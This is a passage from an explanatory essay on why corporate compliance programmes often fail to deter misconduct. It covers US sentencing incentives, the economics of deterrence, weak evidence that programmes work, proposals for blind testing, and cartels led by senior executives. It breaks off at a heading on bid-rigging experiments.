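# Why corporate compliance programmes fail to deter misconduct, and what this implies for technology firms and AI developers

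## What a compliance programme is and how it is meant to work

A compliance programme is the set of policies, training, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline that a firm uses to try to keep its staff from breaking the law. Nearly every large company has one, but some companies with thorough programmes still commit serious crimes. Wils (2012), in *Antitrust Compliance Programmes & Optimal Antitrust Enforcement*, quotes William Kolasky, a US Justice Department official, on a company whose general counsel had trained the senior executives in antitrust law, set stiff penalties for breaches, and insisted on staying with one executive throughout a meeting with his main foreign competitor. The two executives introduced themselves, exchanged business cards and chatted about their families. They had been fixing prices together for years, and had staged the introduction so that the lawyer wouldn't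 find out.

Governments now leave much of the policing of companies to the companies themselves. Prosecutors consider a firm's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge the firm, and judges may reduce its fine because of the programme. Developers of advanced AI models also police themselves, in part through safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

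### The parts of a standard programme

The closest thing to an official template for a compliance programme comes from the US Sentencing Commission, an agency within the judicial branch that writes sentencing guidelines. Federal judges must consult these guidelines but need not follow them. The current chapter on convicted organisations, *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), lists seven minimum requirements for an effective programme.

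The firm needs written standards and procedures, in practice a code of conduct and internal controls. The board must understand the programme and oversee it. A senior manager must carry overall responsibility, and whoever runs the programme day to day, usually a compliance officer, must have adequate resources and direct access to the board. The firm must try to keep people with a record of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority. It must train its staff, including directors. It must monitor and audit for criminal conduct, check periodically whether the programme works, and offer a hotline or similar channel through which employees can report suspicions without fear of retaliation. It must reward compliance and discipline both offenders and those who failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. When it finds a crime, it must respond and fix the weaknesses that allowed it.

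Firms are meant to base all of this on a periodic assessment of risk. A firm whose salespeople can set prices, for example, needs procedures to prevent price-fixing. The Commission otherwise leaves the details to the firm, and a small business can meet the standard with informal staff meetings and a manager who walks around observing. The Commission also accepts that one offence does not necessarily prove a programme ineffective, though repeated similar misconduct counts against the firm. This is reasonable because no system catches everything, but it leaves judges and prosecutors to decide what would prove a programme ineffective.

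Hui Chen, who advised the Justice Department on compliance from 2015 to 2017, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sort the parts of a compliance programme by purpose. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), they write that training is meant to prevent misconduct, hotlines to detect it, and codes of conduct to bring behaviour into line with company policy and outside rules.

### From defence scandals to a discount on fines

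The compliance model grew out of American corporate scandals in the 1970s and 1980s, in which many defence firms defrauded the federal government. Contractors responded by forming the Defense Industry Initiative and adopting internal policies to prevent and report misconduct. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, explains that this suited both sides because firms kept control of the process and reduced the disruption of outside regulation, while regulators had less detection work.

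Sentencing law then gave companies a financial incentive to adopt compliance programmes, which had until then been purely voluntary. Congress created the Sentencing Commission in 1984, when senators worried that companies could treat small fines as a cost of doing business. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the Commission's own history of the subject, describes a first draft from 1986 with two ways to set a corporate fine, one based on the firm's culpability and ability to pay, and the other on the harm done and the likelihood of detection. The idea of treating a compliance programme as a mitigating factor came from hearings held after a 1988 discussion paper. The Commission adopted it, and the guidelines took effect on 1 November 1991.

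A judge calculates the range of possible fines from a base fine and a culpability score, and the discount lowers the score. The base fine is the greatest of three amounts: the firm's gain from the offence, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table of offence levels. The culpability score starts at 5. An effective programme takes off 3 points, and prompt self-reporting, with full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, takes off 5. For a base fine of $10 million, with no other adjustments, the ranges are as follows:

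| Position of the firm | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| No programme, no self-report | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective programme only | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Self-report only | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

For a firm with a score of 5 points, a compliance programme alone cuts the lowest possible fine by 60 per cent. Self-reporting brings the score to zero and cuts that fine by 95 per cent, even without a programme. Writers on compliance, including Soltes, often describe reductions of up to 95 per cent as the reward for having a programme. In an organisation with 5,000 or more employees, the judge adds 5 points if a high-level manager took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it, and the firm then usually loses the programme discount as well. Courts have very rarely granted that discount.

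The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting frauds, required the Commission to ensure that its guidelines were sufficient to deter and punish corporate crime. In 2004 the Commission moved its criteria from the commentary into a separate guideline. The new guideline spelled out the board's duties, required training, including for the firm's leaders, and called for an organisational culture that encourages ethical conduct.

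Firms faced other pressure to adopt compliance programmes too. Stucke's *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* lists further sections of Sarbanes-Oxley that make public companies disclose their compliance efforts, as well as stock exchange rules that require an ethics code. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware have a duty to try in good faith to ensure that an adequate internal reporting system exists. Senior Justice Department officials also told prosecutors to weigh a firm's programme when deciding whether to charge it.

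An industry of consultants, trainers and software vendors followed. Stucke notes that one association of in-house compliance and ethics staff grew from 19 members in 1992 to more than 1,200 in 2012. Soltes cites a 2011 survey that put the average multinational's spending on compliance at more than $3.5 million a year. Citigroup reported 26,000 compliance staff in 2015. Chen and Soltes think many executives keep paying because they fear greater liability if they spend too little, not because they believe the money does much good.

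### Who answers for an employee's crime

Legal systems differ on whether a compliance programme protects a firm. Under vicarious liability, the general rule in US federal criminal law, a firm is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in their work, whatever it did to prevent them. The rule applies even if an employee broke the firm's express instructions, as long as the employee acted within their authority and meant, at least in part, to benefit the firm. Stucke defends this feature of the rule because price-fixing and bribery can profit a firm even when they breach its own code. Automatic immunity for any firm with an ethics programme would therefore weaken its reason to obey the law.

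Under duty-based liability, a firm's liability depends on whether it took required steps, such as monitoring, reporting or adequate prevention. Soltes gives the example of Italy's Law 231 of 2001, under which a firm avoids a charge by proving that it had an effective compliance system before the alleged offence. In the law's first test, in 2009, a Milan court accepted the programme of the construction company Impregilo, although the case concerned its chief executive and chairman. In a 2006 study by Italy's internal auditors, 91 per cent of the firms sampled had already built such a programme or were building one.

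Many large cases end in a settlement. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend charges while the firm pays and carries out agreed reforms, which often include changes to the compliance programme.

### When an offence pays

The economic reasoning behind all this is short. An offence pays when

gain > probability of detection × penalty.

Suppose a bribe wins a contract worth $10 million in profit, the authorities catch one such bribe in ten, and the fine is $50 million. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the company still expects to profit from the bribe. The state can make such bribes unprofitable on average by raising the fine above $100 million or by catching more than one in five. Wils makes the same point about antitrust offences, which benefit the company unless the authorities detect them and punish them heavily enough to take away the illegal gain. Embezzlement is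 different because the company is the victim and has a strong reason to stop it.

A firm pays bribes or fixes prices only through people, and each of them has personal incentives separate from the firm's. A sales manager may gain a bonus or promotion, or avoid missing a target, but risks dismissal, or prison where the law provides for it. Most parts of a compliance programme act on these personal incentives.

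| Part of the programme | Term in the employee's sum | Effect on the firm's own sum |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Penalty: the firm can punish a breach of a clear rule | Little by itself |
| Training | The employee's estimate of detection and penalty | Fewer offences committed through ignorance |
| Monitoring, audits and hotline | Probability of detection by the employer | Higher risk of a fine only if the finding reaches the authorities |
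| Discipline and pay | Penalty up, gain down | Little by itself |
| Responsible officer and reports to the board | None directly; they keep the other parts working | Senior people learn of offences and can stop them |

Some parts of the template do not depend on employees weighing the gain from misconduct against the risk of punishment. When a firm screens candidates for senior posts or tries to build an ethical culture, it wants people who would refuse a bribe even if they would profit from taking it.

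Invented figures show how a bribe can benefit a manager but not the firm. Suppose the fine for the bribe rises to $150 million. The firm now expects to lose $15 million for a gain of $10 million, so it would rather its managers stayed honest. But one manager would collect a $200,000 bonus for a one in ten chance of losing a job worth $1 million to him. His expected loss is $100,000, so he pays the bribe. If better monitoring raises his chance of being caught to one in four, his expected loss becomes $250,000, more than his bonus, and he no longer gains by paying the bribe. A programme should work best in this situation, because preventing the bribe is in the firm's own interest.

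With the fine back at $50 million, the firm gains overall if the manager pays the bribe, so it has no financial reason to catch him. It may still want the legal protection a programme brings, and the cheapest way to get it is cosmetic compliance, a programme that looks adequate to courts and regulators but does little to change conduct.

Slow detection widens the gap between the firm's incentives and the employee's. Wils imagines a divisional manager who fears missing his targets and knows that his counterparts at rival firms are open to a cartel. The manager reasons that the authorities will probably never find it, that if they do, it will be ten years later, after he has retired, and that only the company will be fined. His own expected penalty is close to zero, however large the corporate fine. Wils adds that a real threat of imprisonment would change the manager's calculation substantially.

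### How a programme can help or harm enforcement

Wils, a hearing officer at the European Commission writing in a personal capacity, points out that this manager reaches his conclusion after a day of antitrust compliance training. He argues that a programme has value to society only if its benefits for enforcement outweigh its harmful effects and its cost, and only if nobody could obtain the same benefits more cheaply. He was writing about antitrust law, but few of the effects he lists are specific to it.

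A programme can help in three ways:

- It prevents an offence that would otherwise have taken place, either directly or by changing the norms of the company.
- It brings an offence already under way to an earlier end.
- It leads to a report to the authorities that they would otherwise have received later, at greater cost, or never. They can then punish the offence, and its victims can seek redress.

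It can do harm in two:

- Employees inclined to break the law learn from the training how to do it more effectively, or how to avoid detection and punishment. Wils thinks the risk is greatest with mock dawn raids, in which staff rehearse a surprise inspection by the competition authority, since a cartel member who sits through one finds out what the inspectors look for.
- The firm discovers an offence through its own programme and then hides or destroys the evidence instead of reporting it.

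The second kind of harm occurs when a firm uses monitoring to hide misconduct. An audit that uncovers a cartel raises the manager's risk of being caught by his employer, but if the firm then shreds the files, it lowers its own risk of being caught by anyone else. Wils also mentions the possibility, from the economic literature, that such a firm might even reward the employees involved.

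## Do programmes reduce misconduct? What the studies measure and find

Weighing a compliance programme's benefits against its harms, as Wils proposes, requires knowing how many offences it prevents. Few researchers have managed to find this out. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese points out in *Building Better Compliance* that the US Justice Department surveys people every year about the crimes they have suffered, but no agency collects comparable figures on companies. He reads the research so far as showing that internal compliance systems have at most a small positive effect on how well firms obey the law.

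Garrett and Mitchell (2020), two American law professors, are harsher in *Testing Compliance*. They argue that firms and regulators judge a programme by its budget, its apparent good intentions and its similarity to what other firms do. They call this "hope-based compliance".

### Programmes, codes and conduct

It is much easier to learn whether firms have a programme than whether it changes what their staff do. Australia's competition regulator has encouraged firms since 1991 to adopt programmes for competition and consumer law, and has sometimes forced them to. Parker and Nielsen, in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses on how far they had adopted such programmes. The answers show how widely firms have followed the regulator's advice, but a firm with every recommended feature may still break the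 law as often as a firm with none. Research on codes of conduct has a similar gap. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, found that most studies dealt with how common codes were, what they contained and what people thought of them.

A better design compares firms' programmes with an outcome that does not depend on the firms' own opinion of them. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly asked corporations which measures they used against workplace inequality, then compared their answers with the figures on women and minorities that corporations file with the federal government. Garrett and Mitchell report that some measures had modest positive effects, but many had no effect or were associated with worse results. The make-up of a workforce is only a rough guide to misconduct, since it can change for reasons unrelated to discrimination.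 Garrett and Mitchell nevertheless think that the evidence on worker protection supports the legal scholar Kim Krawiec's argument that internal programmes may largely be window dressing.

Schell-Busey's own results were more favourable. In a meta-analysis, she converted the results of many studies to a common scale and averaged them. Codes had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, and so did enforcement of the code and support from top management. But some of the studies she pooled measured what people judged to be right or said they would do, rather than what they actually did, and a manager who tells a researcher that he would refuse a bribe might still accept one.

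Other evidence also suggests that people's intentions don't always match their behaviour. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. To their surprise, several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. They concluded that researchers should consider an "ethical impulse" as well as an "ethical calculus". If some employees break rules on impulse, without weighing a bonus against the risk of dismissal, then better monitoring and stiffer discipline will do less to stop them than the economic model predicts.

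A code probably needs active enforcement to have much effect. The CIPD, a British professional body for human resources staff, tells employers this and advises them to enforce their codes consistently across all employees. Many firms are inconsistent. Chen and Soltes have seen companies punish junior employees, or those with less potential, while protecting high earners and senior executives.

The research behind this advice is thin. According to *Good apples in good barrels*, a paper on code enforcement, meta-analyses suggest that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, but only a limited number of studies support the finding. The paper itself argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. According to Smith School of Business' *Building a pipeline of ethical leaders*, the researchers Maerz and Stackhouse found that ethical leadership likewise mainly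 benefits employees who are already inclined to honesty. If both results hold up, programmes have the most influence on people who are already less likely to commit misconduct.

It is unclear whether compliance programmes work better when prosecutors impose them on convicted firms, often under an outsider's supervision. Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin examined nearly 275 companies that US authorities prosecuted between 2001 and 2018, and found no correlation between reoffending and a requirement to carry out audits or accept a corporate monitor, an outsider who oversees the firm's reforms. However, they measured reoffending by further prosecutions, and Coglianese notes that such counts depend on what enforcers do as well as how firms behave. Prosecutors may also impose monitors on the firms they trust least. If so, the monitors may have reduced reoffending among firms that would otherwise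 have reoffended more often than the rest.

### Outside inspection

The evidence for government enforcement, especially regular inspection, is somewhat better. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime deterrence, grouped into new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the single strategies, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations deterred both companies and individuals more consistently. The researchers recommend regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, alongside other measures.

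There is reason to be cautious about these findings. The criminologist John Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as diligent and systematic, but said that the underlying studies had limitations for most of its tests. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, rates its confidence in that review as low. It gives a high rating to an earlier, less encouraging review by several of the same researchers, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), which concluded that little was known about how to prevent corporate crime.

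Research on particular regulators also supports inspection. Kalev and Dobbin studied a US federal office that reviews the personnel practices of government contractors and can bar them from further contracts. Its reviews raised minority representation, though less in the 1980s than in the 1970s. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton found that firms' largest cuts in pollution followed regulation rather than pressure from local communities or activists. Some contaminated discharges fell by 80 to 90 per cent.

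News of penalties against other firms seems to have much less effect. The same three researchers picked enforcement cases publicised by the US Environmental Protection Agency and surveyed managers at facilities in the same state and industry as each case. Only about 40 per cent had heard of the case. The managers who knew most about the agency's enforcement were no more likely than the rest to say they had taken steps to improve compliance.

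A firm that expects an inspection has a reason to make its own monitoring work, so inspections and internal programmes might strengthen each other. The 2016 review does not settle this, because it covers combinations of different government measures but none that include firms' own programmes.

### What firms count

Companies have much better access to their own staff than researchers do, but few are confident that they measure the right things. Chen and Soltes cite a survey by Deloitte and the trade publication *Compliance Week* in which only 70 per cent of firms tried to measure the effectiveness of their compliance programmes. A third of those, or fewer than one in four of all the firms surveyed, were confident that they used the right measures.

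The most common test of training is the share of employees who complete it. A firm may call its course effective if 90 or 95 per cent of staff finish, even though the figure does not measure what anyone learned. Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2012 over the bribery of a government official, had received seven training sessions and 35 reminders about such conduct. He later said that on a training call an employee could give his name, quietly hang up and still count as having attended. Peterson had an obvious interest in belittling the programme, but a completion rate could not have disproved his claim. The Justice Department did not prosecute the bank, and many took this as approval of its compliance methods.

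Other popular measures have similar faults. A signed statement that an employee has read the code helps the firm dismiss him for breaking it, but he may have signed without reading it. If a firm disciplined five people, it may have caught everyone who broke the rules or only a tenth of them. Staff surveys miss many of the people who know most about misconduct, because employees who have cheated or seen a colleague cheat may prefer not to answer. Employees' good test scores after a course are weak evidence that it taught them anything unless the firm also tested them beforehand, since they may have known the answers already.

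Better guidance has not solved the problem. As the Justice Department's compliance adviser, Chen drafted questions to help prosecutors judge whether a programme worked, and the department published them in 2017. They were not meant as a checklist, but firms quickly began using them as a manual. Soltes saw some firms pick out data that supported their existing practices. That year, participants at a meeting convened by the US health department listed more than 550 possible indicators for health care organisations, far more than most firms could sensibly choose between.

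### Recorded cases and hidden offences

Counting offences seems the obvious alternative, but a firm can count only the offences it finds:

recorded cases = offences committed × share detected.

Invented figures show how misleading the count can be:

| | Offences committed | Share detected | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 5 per cent | 5 |
| Firm B | 40 | 20 per cent | 8 |

Firm B has far less misconduct than firm A and is much more likely to catch it, but it looks worse because it records more cases. If firm A adopted a programme that made it like firm B, its offences would fall by 60 per cent while its recorded cases would rise by 60 per cent. A board that saw only the recorded cases might conclude that the programme had failed. A manager who wanted the figures to look good could reduce recorded cases by putting less effort into detecting misconduct.

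US law requires banks to watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions. According to Garrett and Mitchell, the American bank Wachovia set its filters to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month because it did not have enough staff to review more. The number of alerts therefore depended on how many the bank could review, not on how much suspicious money passed through it.

Hotlines raise the same difficulty. Many calls may mean that misconduct is rising or that employees trust the hotline enough to use it, while few calls may mean that there is little to report or that people fear retaliation. Chen and Soltes suggest that firms combine test calls to see whether the line works, data on who uses it and why, the time the firm takes to investigate, and surveys of how comfortable staff feel about calling. They then recommend regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor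 while holding others constant. If calls rise although access to the line, its performance and employees' comfort with it stay the same, misconduct has probably increased.

This improves on a raw count, but it depends on measuring employees' comfort accurately, and frightened employees may not answer a survey honestly. Even a hotline that runs perfectly is of little use if managers ignore the complaints. Firms therefore need to check what happens to complaints, for example by lodging sample ones and tracking the response through to a result.

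Governments have the same problem with enforcement statistics. Coglianese observes that a year without any enforcement action could mean that everyone complied or that violations were widespread. Lund and Sarin tried to avoid this problem by using reports of suspicious financial activity, consumer complaints and whistleblower tips, which suggested that corporate crime was rising while prosecutions fell. These sources measure misconduct more directly than prosecutions do, but a rise in tips may also mean that more people have learned where to send them.

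Random inspections can measure how common violations are without waiting for them to come to light. In the early 2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency chose one important rule each on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, and inspected several hundred facilities at random. The share of facilities breaking the rule ranged from about 35 per cent for hazardous waste to just over 60 per cent for water. The US tax authority has also long used random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay.

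### Testing a programme, and why few firms do it

Garrett and Mitchell want firms to test conduct directly. In a blind test, compliance staff slip a case with a known right answer into an employee's ordinary work and watch what the employee does. A bank might plant a fake suspicious transaction, or a factory a borderline emissions reading that calls for a second look. Where the risks are greater, the firm could have someone ask an employee abroad for a bribe, or stage misconduct to see whether colleagues report it. Many companies already do something similar when they send their staff fake phishing emails.

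Blind tests help with the detection problem because the firm knows how many cases it planted. Suppose a bank plants 50 fake transactions and its staff flag 10 of them, a detection rate of 20 per cent. If they also catch 8 real offences in the same period, there were probably about 40 real offences in total. The true number may well be higher, because real offenders try to hide what they do, so staff will probably miss a larger share of real offences than of planted ones.

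Before paying to train everyone, a firm can use the same method to test whether new training changes behaviour. It trains some employees first, ideally chosen at random, and compares how they and the untrained employees handle the planted cases.

Blind tests fail if employees can recognise them. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does laboratory work for local police, dealt with this by giving a Starbucks card to fingerprint examiners who correctly guessed that a case was a test. Those who guessed wrong paid the laboratory's chief executive a dollar. The laboratory soon learned what gave its tests away and was able to use them widely. Blind tests best suit routine work of this kind, and it is hard to see how a compliance officer would run one on a chief executive who was planning a fraud.

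Few companies seem to do any of this. Garrett and Mitchell's research assistants read the public websites of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies. Of these companies, 81 published a code of conduct, 76 described their training and 77 explained where employees could report misconduct anonymously. Ninety mentioned some effort to audit or assess compliance, but nearly all of them meant only that anyone could report a breach and that an audit committee could look into it. Firms might test their programmes privately, but Garrett and Mitchell got the impression from discussions with compliance chiefs and lawyers that this does not typically happen.

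Firms have understandable reasons for not testing their programmes. A test that reveals misconduct, or a useless programme, creates a record that prosecutors, plaintiffs or journalists may later use against the company. The test can also embarrass the staff who designed the programme and leave them without the money to replace it. Employees may resent the suspicion. Many compliance officers are lawyers or industry insiders with no training in designing experiments. And since authorities rarely ask for proof that a programme works, a company that takes these risks may get little in return. Garrett and Mitchell call these pressures together the compliance trap.

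Regulators also have reasons not to check whether the programmes they require are effective. Finding that one doesn't work would show that they had wasted money and missed a chance to do something better. Garrett and Mitchell reviewed a sample of court-approved settlements that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached between 1999 and 2009. Many required measures much like those that experts for the agency or for plaintiffs had criticised in litigation.

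The German engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty in 2008 after paying more than $1.4 billion in bribes over more than a decade, and agreed to four years of supervision by two monitors. By all accounts at the time, the supervision went well. In 2014 a group of reporters asked to see the monitors' reports, but the Justice Department opposed the request. It argued that publication would discourage candour, which is a reasonable worry, but it also endorsed Siemens's complaint that publication would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme. Garrett and Mitchell find it hard to understand why prosecutors would want to keep such a roadmap from other companies if it could prevent bribery. The judge agreed that much of the material was commercial and exempt from disclosure, but ordered Siemens to give him documents for further private review.

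Garrett and Mitchell propose a law requiring public companies to test their compliance programmes and report the results regularly to the federal government. Each company could choose its own programme and tests, but would have to disclose its methods, its data and the outcomes it measured. The reports would contain summary statistics, not details of individual incidents. They would be confidential, and neither regulators nor private plaintiffs could use them against the company. But a company that failed to file a report, or lied in one, would face fines or the loss of its government contracts or stock exchange listing.

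Critics of earlier proposals for confidentiality feared that firms would use it to hide wrongdoing, and a court once warned that a similar privilege could shield the best evidence of discrimination. Garrett and Mitchell partly answer this by making the tests compulsory, so that a firm would have to give something in exchange for secrecy. But a firm that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones, and a regulator who noticed could not use the results in enforcement. The duty to disclose methods would help only if someone in government had the skill and time to read the reports critically.

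### What follows from the missing evidence

A lack of evidence that compliance programmes work does not show that they fail, so Garrett and Mitchell go too far when they conclude that we should regard the turn to compliance as a failure unless someone tests it. Researchers cannot observe misconduct that a programme prevents, such as a bribe that an employee never offers. Firms may also adopt or expand programmes because they face unusual risks or have just been through a scandal, so a useful programme can look worthless when researchers compare these firms with others.

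Even a sizeable benefit can be hard to detect in a firm's records. Suppose a firm has about 100 offences a year and detects 20 per cent of them. If a new programme prevents a quarter of the offences and the detection rate stays the same, recorded cases fall from about 20 to about 15. Chance alone would commonly move the annual count by four or five, so a researcher comparing the years before and after the programme usually could not tell the improvement from luck. If the programme also improved detection, recorded cases might not fall at all.

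But this argument doesn't show that programmes work, and it is weaker where researchers have had independent data. The workplace studies by Kalev and her colleagues could have detected large benefits, but mostly found small ones or none. A large company also has little excuse for uncertainty, because it could run blind tests on its own staff at modest cost. Outside researchers often have only recorded cases to work with, whereas the company can plant fifty suspicious transactions and count how many its employees report.

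## Cartels: wrongdoing by managers who know the rules

Blind tests are of little use against senior executives, and this matters most for cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Stephan (2009), in *Hear no Evil, See no Evil*, argues that compliance programmes do not prevent cartels unless the individuals involved face criminal penalties. People who run cartels usually know that they are breaking the law, so training does little to stop them. They also go to great lengths to hide what they are doing, so auditors struggle to find it. Because they usually hold senior posts, a compliance programme, which needs the support of top management, may depend on the people involved in the cartel.

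### Training people who already know

Training prevents offences committed out of ignorance, but few cartel members seem to be ignorant of the rules. In the 1990s the FBI secretly filmed producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, meeting in hotel rooms to agree prices. In *International Cartels* (1999), Spratling, then a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, describes them joking about who would fill the empty chairs at one meeting. One man suggested their largest American customer, and another suggested the FBI. In a British case about toy prices, someone emailed colleagues to warn them never to put anything in writing because "it's highly illegal".

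Berzins and Sofo (2008), in *The inability of compliance strategies to prevent collusive conduct*, reviewed 69 investigations from 11 jurisdictions and found that the participants knew their conduct was illegal in 71 per cent of them. Training might have helped in some of the others. Stephan accepts that an employee may know price-fixing is a crime without realising that an agreement on discounts or surcharges can amount to price-fixing. But he cites two British bus companies, Arriva and FirstGroup, whose managers shared out markets in clear disregard of recent training.

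Wils warned that training could also teach offenders how to avoid detection, and a recent German case supports his warning. In May 2025 the Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's federal cartel office, imposed fines of almost €6 million on the headphone maker Sennheiser, three employees, and Sonova, which had bought Sennheiser's consumer business. Since at least 2015, Sennheiser's staff had monitored the retail prices of its premium headphones and persuaded dealers to raise prices that fell too far below the recommended level. The staff had received antitrust training, and according to the authority they used that knowledge to cover up the price-fixing. They wrote about these interventions in code, describing them as matters of dealers' compliance with the company's distribution criteria.

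The practice continued on a smaller scale after Sonova took over the business in March 2022, and ended with a surprise inspection that September. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said the case illustrated that companies must put compliance measures into practice as well as adopt them. The law firm Linklaters noted in *Vertical competition law compliance in practice* that Sennheiser's compliance programme did not save it from a fine. This was not strictly a cartel, because the agreements were between a manufacturer and its dealers rather than between competitors. The case shows that training can backfire in the way Wils described, but not how often it does.

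### Auditing people who hide the evidence

An antitrust audit typically covers documents, emails and telephone records, along with interviews of staff who set prices or deal with competitors. Kolasky (2002), in *Antitrust Compliance Programs*, lists warning signs for auditors to look for. Cartel members have found ways around many of them:

| Evidence of a cartel | How members have hidden it |
|---|---|
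| Notes and emails | Destroyed papers after meetings; used private email accounts and encrypted messages |
| Telephone calls | Used unregistered mobile phones, home numbers and code names |
| Travel expenses | Paid in cash or recorded the cost as something else |
| Meetings with competitors | Met around trade association events; wrote false agendas and minutes |
| Matching price rises | Staggered their announcements |
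| Steady market shares and year-end sales between competitors | Harder to hide, because the agreement itself produces them |

The last of these signs appeared in the lysine cartel, whose members assigned each firm a share of total sales. At the end of the year, a firm that had sold more than its share bought lysine from one that had sold less. An auditor could notice such a purchase without finding any incriminating emails. But competitors also trade with each other for legitimate reasons, so the auditor would have to ask the executives for an explanation.

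Some cartels hid so much that the authorities could not be sure the cartels had ended. The European Commission said in its decision on the carbonless paper cartel that almost no minutes, invitations or lists of participants had survived. Members of the graphite electrodes cartel gave companies code names such as "BMW" and "Pinot", and kept the cartel going for a year after the Commission began to investigate.

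Kolasky describes an executive who followed his company's rules while staging an introduction to a competitor he had known for years. Company policy required him to notify the general counsel's office before meeting a competitor, so he did, saying that they would discuss an exchange of technology. The general counsel never left the executive's side, even when he went to the bathroom, and could then vouch that nobody had discussed prices. Meanwhile, the two executives went on dining, playing golf and running a worldwide cartel together.

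Other employees knew about the relationship. When the competitor phoned while the general counsel was nearby, they used a code name for the caller, as instructed. Kolasky advises auditors to talk to executives' assistants as well as the executives. This is sensible advice, but an assistant who tells the truth would be accusing their boss, and Stephan thinks employees are less likely to come forward when senior executives are involved.

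### When the offenders run the programme

Senior managers decide how much money compliance receives and what happens to people who break the rules. Stephan points out that managers who belong to a cartel can underfund the compliance programme or set up a cosmetic one with no serious means of detection. According to Kolasky, such executives often have significant responsibilities in the antitrust programme. Spratling urged company lawyers to ask what executives planned to do in their free time at trade association meetings, and to look into the travel plans of competitors' executives. He said this would have stopped many cartels, provided the lawyers were not fired for proposing it.

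The best-known example of a cartel run by senior managers involves the Swiss drug company F. Hoffmann-La Roche. It took part in a group of vitamin cartels that operated between September 1989 and February 1999, according to European Commission findings reported in The Tan Sheet's *Vitamin price fixing* (2001). Spratling describes the cartels as organised much like a single company, which one member called "Vitamins, Inc." The firms' marketing heads, product managers and regional managers met every year for two or three days to set prices and sales volumes around the world. Division presidents and marketing heads also met every year to review the results, and more junior executives met at least every quarter to carry out the agreement.

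In 1997 Roche pleaded guilty to taking part in a different cartel, in citric acid, and paid a $14 million fine. Some of its senior executives knew about both cartels and could have left the larger vitamins cartel at that point. Spratling says they instead arranged false statements to the authorities, took further steps to hide the vitamins cartel, and continued to lead it.

Two years later Roche agreed to pay $500 million for its leading role in the vitamins cartel. This was the largest criminal fine ever, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999). Kuno Sommer, Roche's former director of worldwide vitamin marketing, pleaded guilty to taking part in the cartel and lying to investigators in 1997, the U.S. Department of Justice later reported. He received four months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Another former executive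 received five months and a $150,000 fine, according to Pink Sheet's *Vitamin price-fixing*. By 2002 Kolasky put Roche's total fines and damages at more than $1 billion.

Better training would hardly have changed the minds of Roche executives who had just watched their company plead guilty to the same offence. A company lawyer who discovered the vitamins cartel in 1997 might have had to report it to someone involved in it.

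### How senior are cartel members?

Senior managers took part in most of the cartels that authorities have uncovered, though few of these lasted as long or spread as widely as the vitamins cartel. Stephan lists 40 international cartels, prosecuted in Europe or the United States between 1998 and 2009, for which official documents gave the positions of the people involved. In 16, the participants included a chairman, president, chief executive or managing director, though sometimes only of a subsidiary. In eight, they were all sales, marketing, product, account or project staff. Most of the remaining 16 involved general managers, vice-presidents or heads of divisions. Stephan concludes that the heads of business units and subsidiaries organised the majority of cartels.

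Other studies also link cartels to senior managers. Berzins and Sofo found senior managers involved in 80 per cent of their 69 cases. Gallo and colleagues found that 69 per cent of individual defendants in the American antitrust prosecutions they studied were corporate officers. Padival and Srinivasan reviewed 33 European Commission decisions in *Collusive Strategies in EC Cartel Cases and Implications for Antitrust Compliance Programs* (2019) and advised firms to watch for senior management involvement.

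All these figures come from cartels that authorities caught, which may differ from those they missed. If senior managers run half of all cartels, and authorities catch 20 per cent of those but only 5 per cent of the others, senior managers will have run 80 per cent of the cartels caught. This could happen if senior managers run larger cartels, which attract more attention. But senior managers may also be better at hiding their cartels, in which case the true share run by senior managers would be higher than the studies suggest.

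The samples also leave out a programme's successes, such as a cartel that a company's lawyers discovered and quietly ended. Spratling said that many firms had recently applied for leniency, meaning immunity or a reduced penalty for reporting a cartel, because their compliance programmes had detected the cartel early. This saved one company at least $100 million. But he gave no figure for how many applications began this way, and he was trying to persuade companies to invest in compliance, so his claim is weak evidence that programmes often detect cartels. Stephan found little evidence that audits uncover well-hidden ones.

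Kolasky also reported that the companies his colleagues investigated rarely had effective antitrust programmes. If so, many prosecuted cartels are poor evidence of what an effective programme can do. The case of the general counsel who sat through the staged meeting is a better test, because he had trained the executives thoroughly and enforced his rules in person.

### An experiment with suspected bid-riggers

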